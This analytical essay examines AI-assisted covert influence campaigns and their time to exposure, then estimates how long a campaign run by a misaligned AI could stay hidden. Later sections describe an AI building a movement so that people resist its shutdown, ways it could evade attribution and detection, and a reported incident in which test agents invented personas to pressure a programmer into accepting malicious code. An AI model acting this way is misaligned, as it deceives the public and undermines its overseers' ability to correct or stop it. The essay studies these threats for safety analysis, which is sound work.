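It is hard to say when Dark Clark was first exposed. The emails to schools show that it was running at least four months before OpenAI's report. But its operators claimed credit for earlier stunts that investigators had already linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. One was an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Journalists had published leaked documents about Politology in February 2026, and in July other researchers found that the network had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology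 ran Dark Clark. If it did, the public had learned about the operator months before OpenAI's report. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's findings revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation that offered articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States under the names of seven invented journalists. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft emails to editors. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles, including Middle East Monitor and the section of Daily Kos where users can post without staff review. The oldest article that OpenAI found dated from July 2025, about 15 months before its report, and the newest from October 2026.

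Editors saw the supposed journalists' work for more than a year, apparently without realising that one operation was behind it. Each editor would have seen only a few freelance submissions in good English. Darren Linvill, who also tracks Spamouflage, said AI had made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The same operators' social media comments, also written with ChatGPT, attracted little attention. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a hired company but could not identify it.

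### Anthropic's case, and a client that changed suppliers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had exposed a more automated operation in April 2025. A commercial service was using Claude to write for more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X, which were meant to promote the political aims of several clients. Claude also decided when each account should like, share or comment on real users' posts, so it made some choices that the Zurich researchers had kept for themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know when the service began using Claude.

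OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year, probably this one, to a group OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The group had used one company's model and then another's. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. If neither company had shared its findings, each might have recorded the group as a new operator.

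Operators also sometimes return to the company that banned them. A year after reporting on a commercial Russian operation, OpenAI (2025) found the same operation using its models to promote a news brand aimed at Africa.

### What operators reveal in their prompts

Several groups have used ChatGPT to prepare reports about their own covert work. One example is the user linked to Chinese police whose status reports OpenAI described in February 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked for help editing work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid discovery. The accounts also asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. The operators of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports.

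These documents can show an investigator what operators did without AI. OpenAI would have had little chance of learning from its own records about a fake email to Peruvian schools if the operators had not described it in a report. Outsiders needed hackers to get similar documents from the Internet Research Agency and the Social Design Agency, but the Dark Clark operators typed theirs into an OpenAI product.

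The reports still need checking, because Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for matching press stories before accepting that an event had happened.

Company records show what a user asked for, but not necessarily where the text appeared or how many people read it. OpenAI, for example, did not know who received Dark Clark's reports. A virtual private network can also hide where a request came from. OpenAI has to find these users among a huge number of people with ordinary reasons to polish an article or write to their boss. The Iranian requests for help with journalism may have looked innocent one at a time.

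The companies' records could still provide much better start dates. OpenAI presumably knows when each banned account sent its first prompt, but its report on the Burke Institute does not include those dates. Publishing them would show how long the operators had used ChatGPT before the company noticed, even if the operation itself was older. Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular reports on such threats, as social media companies do.

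### Models that no company can watch

If operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company receives this evidence, because no company sees their prompts or the internal reports they draft with the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut down a system run this way.

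Not everyone who uses an open-weight model is this well hidden, because many rent access from a company that runs the model for them and may keep records. Operators who run their fake accounts with a private model may also still use ChatGPT for office work, in which case one careless employee could expose the whole campaign.

Otherwise, investigators have to rely mostly on platforms' records of how accounts behave. But Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, who studies AI and cybersecurity, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". An agent could post at irregular hours and give each account its own habits, which would remove some of the patterns that exposed older networks.

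Reddit's spam filters caught more than half of the Zurich accounts, but this did not expose the test. An automated campaign might expect similar losses and keep opening new accounts.

### The delays so far

The table gives the earliest activity that can be dated in each case. Some of the campaigns may have started much earlier.

| Case | Earliest dated activity | Made public | Time between | Exposer and evidence | What the AI did |
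|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich test | November 2024 | 26 April 2025 | About 5 months | The researchers' own disclosure | Wrote comments that people checked |
| Service using Claude | Unknown | April 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic, from use of its model | Wrote posts and chose when accounts reacted |
| Burke Institute | February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | About 18 months | OpenAI, from AI-written posts | Wrote promotional posts and comments |
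| Israeli for-hire network | By November 2025 | 27 August 2026 | At least 9 months | Meta, from a regional investigation | Wrote comments for automated accounts |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans | First half of 2026 | 27 August 2026 | At least 8 weeks | Meta, from an internal investigation | Made some content, and may have run accounts |
| IntelEye | Summer 2026 | 18 September 2026 | A few months | The New York Times, from officials and researchers | Posted from bought accounts |
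| Chinese agent-run campaign | Unknown | 18 September 2026 | Unknown | The New York Times, from officials and researchers | Reportedly ran every stage |
| Bogus Bylines | July 2025 | 8 October 2026 | About 15 months | OpenAI, from use of ChatGPT | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments |
| Dark Clark | By May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | At least 4 months | OpenAI, from internal reports | Mostly wrote reports, plus some forgeries |

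An average of these figures would mean little. Two of the nine cases have no known start, and three have only a minimum. The Zurich researchers disclosed their own campaign, and IntelEye says it was running an experiment. That leaves the Burke Institute, at about 18 months, and Bogus Bylines, at about 15. The Burke figure starts from a website registration, while the Bogus Bylines figure starts from a published article. Counted from the oldest article in OpenAI's sample, the Burke figure falls to 11 months and becomes the shorter one.

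A company can also discover an operation well before the public hears about it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on another Iranian network but did not mention AI. The network began on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta found it late that year, within months of when it reached Facebook and Instagram but roughly one to two years after it began on X. The public report came in 2026.

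The agent-run campaigns are too new to have long recorded delays, so their short times to exposure in the table do not show that agents are easy to catch. Most of the cases come from Meta, OpenAI and US officials, who can find only what passes through their own systems or attracts their attention. A group that ran an open-weight model privately and posted mostly on Telegram could have been active since 2024 and still be missing from the table.

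## What the record implies for a campaign run by a misaligned AI

In the AI campaigns exposed so far, people seem to have chosen the aims, even when software wrote the posts. Some AI safety writers worry that a misaligned AI could run a campaign for its own purposes, persuading people in order to gain allies and influence. Nobody has found such a campaign. Judging by the record of human operations, one could easily run for a year before anyone published evidence of it, although there are good reasons to doubt how well that record applies.

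### Winning support before taking power

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay from an AI safety forum, describes an AI that understands people and politics well but can run only in a few large data centres, where its owners could switch it off. They probably would if it tried to seize physical infrastructure and failed. It would be safer for the AI to build a movement first, so that many people would object to a shutdown, and seek physical power later. The AI would tailor its messages to two kinds of followers, sincere believers and opportunists.

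The essay describes all this as "very uncertain." The scenario needs a long period in which AI can sway people but cannot yet take over by force. It also needs one AI to be well ahead of the rest, because otherwise some rival would probably try a quicker route. The essay gave the world two out of ten for how closely it met that second condition.

The more general worry about AI systems seeking power is older. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions of it, including Carlsmith's 2024 argument that such systems could pursue power and so undermine human control.

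A misaligned AI might need to persuade only a handful of people. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes how such an AI might talk a research director into dropping a promising safety programme, or a security analyst into suppressing alerts. Eight researchers ranked five such scenarios for the paper, and almost every scenario came first on one list and last on another. On average, they thought a scheming AI would raise the chance of the harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points. Those who found the scenarios less realistic said it would be hard to evade monitors and to coordinate many copies of an AI over a long time.

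Past influence operations are a much better guide to how long an AI could covertly run a mass movement than to how long it could covertly manipulate a security analyst in private conversation, which outside investigators would never see. They are no guide to the extreme case in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), an AI that can convince most people of anything in a single conversation.

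The operations in the record hid who was speaking, but an AI could talk to people under its own name, through a chatbot they had chosen to use, and hide only its goal. Investigators searching for fake accounts would then find nothing, so the estimates below apply only to an AI that works at least partly through false identities.

### A baseline from past delays

The simplest way to turn the record into a forecast is to assume that a hidden campaign has the same chance of exposure every month, however long it has been running. If half of all campaigns come to light within *m* months, the probability that one is still unexposed after *t* months is

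*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

Exposure here means the first public report. The table applies the formula to three possible medians, each based on a figure from the historical record.

| Assumed median delay | Historical figure behind it | Chance of exposure each month | Unexposed after six months | Unexposed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Doppelganger, reported after 3½ months | 16% | 35% | 13% |
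| 2 years | Median length of foreign campaigns in the Princeton database | 2.8% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 years | Secondary Infektion, reported after 5 years 4 months | 1.1% | 93% | 87% |

None of these is a measured median delay. Doppelganger and Secondary Infektion are single cases, and using either as a median assumes it was typical. The Princeton figure comes from many campaigns, but it measures how long they lasted and excludes those not yet discovered. The two-year row is probably the most sensible starting point, but only because the other two are based on extremes.

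Assuming a constant monthly chance of exposure is also crude. More people have a chance to notice a growing campaign each month, so its risk should rise. Exposures also come in bursts, as when Twitter's data on Hong Kong led Graphika to Spamouflage.

Campaigns also differ in how easy they are to find, so the forecast for a campaign that has already stayed hidden for a year should be more pessimistic than the forecast for a new one. If a new campaign is equally likely to belong to each row of the table, it has a 57% chance of lasting a year without exposure. If it does, its chance of lasting another year rises to 75%, because most of the campaigns that are easy to find have been exposed by then.

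The same arithmetic shows that the lack of any report of a misaligned AI's campaign is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that one had started exactly a year ago, and the median time to exposure is two years, a year without any report should lower that chance only to about 0.7%. The calculation gives no reason to think that the original 1% was right.

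### Why an AI might stay hidden longer

The Internet Research Agency had to hire hundreds of people, and one of its job applicants exposed it within weeks. An AI could run thousands of personas using copies of itself, so there would be no employees or applicants to sue for unpaid wages or talk to newspapers such as Novaya Gazeta.

A misaligned AI would also make fewer of the mistakes that helped investigators work out where human operators were based. Spamouflage's staff posted during office hours, and Secondary Infektion's English sounded Russian. An AI can post at any hour and write fluently in dozens of languages. It would not need to repeat headlines, as Spamouflage did, because it can write every post afresh with almost no extra effort. Its accounts might still share verbal habits, but millions of people use the same models to write ordinary posts, so a search for those habits would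 also turn up many innocent accounts.

The lack of a known adversary may matter more than any of this. Investigators found later waves of Doppelganger quickly because they could compare them with years of its earlier material. They also ask who stands to gain from a campaign, which works well when the posts praise the Kremlin. A misaligned AI might promote looser rules for AI companies or greater reliance on AI advice. Many people sincerely support both, and companies have an obvious commercial interest in them, so posts promoting them would raise little suspicion.

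### Why it might be caught sooner

An AI has to run on somebody's computers, and the owner may keep records of everything it writes. No Russian operator was in that position. The AI's developer can discover both the campaign and its author by reading the right log.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a test. AISI had given the agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, left them connected to the internet, and had the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The agents took such action in 10 of 122 runs, and almost all of these actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a programmer to accept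 malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI told the public on 4 August, ten days after the activity began. The agent was trying to finish the task it had been given, so this was not a case of a misaligned AI trying to gain power, and AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

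The incident also shows the limits of this kind of monitoring. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions, and its staff noticed only because the agent's attempt to hide its traffic set off a general alarm. A campaign of polite, well-written posts over an ordinary connection might not have set off any alarm. Levy and colleagues found that AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions, but not when they lacked the documents needed to check the claims. Logs also don't help if the AI has copied itself to a machine whose owner doesn't keep any. A company that finds a campaign may wait months before telling anyone.

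The other weakness is that a movement needs recruits, and some of them will eventually know what they are working for. At the 0.5% yearly chance of going public assumed earlier for the Internet Research Agency's staff, 100 such recruits would have a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year, and 1,000 would be almost certain to have one. Devoted followers may be far more discreet. If each had a 0.01% yearly chance of going public, 1,000 of them would have about a 10% chance of a leak in a year. An AI could also keep its helpers from knowing whom they work for, as Dark Clark's operators apparently did with the researchers they hired in Latin America. Such helpers could not expose the AI, but it also could not count on them to defend it against a shutdown.

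It is hard to say which set of arguments is stronger. If an AI's advantages halved the monthly chance of exposure in the two-year row, the probability of lasting a year unexposed would rise from 71% to 84%. If its weaknesses doubled that chance, the probability would fall to 50%. Only something much more effective at exposing the campaign, such as routine and competent reading of logs, would lower it to Doppelganger's 13%.

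### Could a hidden campaign reach enough people?

The most prominent forecast of large automated campaigns comes from 22 researchers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
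- need little human oversight
- can operate across several platforms.

Their best argument is that an operator could use a swarm to shift opinion without winning debates, by making a view look common, because people tend to move towards what others around them seem to believe. Thousands of apparently unrelated personas, each with a history and a style suited to the group, could settle into many communities at once and agree with one another. In City St George's' *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, co-author Andrea Baronchelli describes this as a shift from persuasion to manipulating perceived social norms.

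A swarm would also be harder to detect, because most methods for finding coordinated accounts look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, and a swarm could vary its posts and timing enough to avoid that. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) argues that nobody can identify such a campaign from single messages, and studies whole campaigns on a simulated platform with up to 100,000 agents. The simulated population's beliefs changed, but only according to rules built into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how real people would respond.

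Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier operations often failed to persuade. They cite a finding that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the cost and slowness of human labour held the agency back, and that AI can remove both. They were considering human operators who use AI, but a misaligned AI could use the same methods. They present the harms as conditional and note that growing public scepticism might limit them. Nine months later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

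*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the best evidence on the sceptical side. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

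Such openings were rare. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and by the end 60% had. On average, views moved by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the case moved views by 0.49 points, roughly ten times as much.

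Older research on campaigning also suggests that political advertising has little effect. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a study in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The effects of persuasion also fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), one set of arguments raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about five a month later.

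The chatbot experiment does not refute the swarm forecast, because it tested one assistant that had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject. A swarm can raise the subject itself and simulate a crowd discussing it. But its posts still need readers, and Secondary Infektion and Spamouflage produced thousands of posts that hardly anyone read. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that social context was a key bottleneck in getting AI-made political content to an audience.

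The experiment does suggest that subtlety makes a campaign less persuasive. Secondary Infektion, which had the longest delay before exposure of the four main operations, rarely persuaded anyone to click. An AI that wanted to build a movement would have to argue more openly and to more people, which would give people more chances to notice it. The five-year delay in the table is therefore probably too long for a campaign that is succeeding, but it may be about right for one that stays small because it targets a few important people.

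Writers on AI safety disagree about whether persuasion could ever win much power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's objection that people adapt to new tactics and that rivals already compete hard for any available power. The post responds that exceptional politicians have repeatedly beaten that competition, and that an AI company can already reach almost a billion people through its chatbots. At that scale, an effect of even one percentage point could decide a close referendum. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of about that size for their stealthy chatbot on a yes-or-no version of their question, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

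### Noticing the campaign but blaming someone else

People could discover a campaign without learning that an AI had started it, as happened on a small scale in the AISI incident. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student, spotted malicious code in the agent's proposed change and warned the project's maintainer. Two accounts then argued with him, including one supposedly belonging to Lena Brandt, a German engineer who said she had reviewed the code and found it safe. Demir began to doubt his own judgement, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He learned that he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI contacted him, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026).

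Demir had everything he needed to stop the attack but almost no evidence of who was behind it. Without AISI's records, the obvious conclusion would have been that an ordinary criminal had written the code.

Frenkel and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Iran and China were already running networks of AI agents. Investigators who found another network behind a political campaign would therefore have good reason to suspect a government or a hired firm first, and they would usually be right. Their normal methods might also lead them to a person, because an AI would probably need somebody to rent a server or open a bank account. That person could look like the operator, and might even believe they were.

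An AI could also leave false clues, as states have done. Secondary Infektion's operators forged documents to make Ukraine look responsible for Russian interference. But an AI might not need false clues, since investigators often attribute a campaign only to "actors in Russia" or never name an operator. Unattributed campaigns are familiar, so one would not by itself make anyone suspect an AI.

Mistaking the AI's campaign for a state's would matter because the remedies are different. Against a state, governments can impose sanctions and platforms can delete accounts. Neither would stop an AI that was still running in a data centre and could open new accounts the next day. The important milestone for this threat is naming the operator, which usually takes longer than the first report. It took about seven months for Doppelganger and at least four and a half years for Spamouflage, and it has never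 happened for Secondary Infektion. The probabilities in the table are therefore closer to a lower limit on how long the AI itself would go unrecognised, unless it was discovered through the logs of the company running it.

### How much AI can change in a year

A one-year delay was a modest part of Secondary Infektion's history, but AI now changes a great deal in a year. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled human would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and is up to 27 hours for the best public models.

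If that pace continued, the length would roughly double in the time it took to expose Doppelganger. It would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and about a hundredfold in two years, though a straight extrapolation that far ahead is unreliable. If a campaign exposed today had run undetected for as long as Secondary Infektion did, it would have started in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

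METR's figures are for software tasks and do not measure how well a model persuades people or evades detection. A more capable successor would not necessarily share the first AI's goals, and investigators would also have better tools by then. A year could still matter even if the campaign did not grow more persuasive. In that time, a government might pass a law or a company might give its AI systems wider permissions, and either could be hard to reverse once many people depended on it.

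Rapid AI progress also makes this scenario less plausible. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* depends on a long period in which AI is good at persuasion but too weak to take power directly. If that period lasts only a year or two, a misaligned AI might do better to stay quiet and wait than to run an influence campaign.
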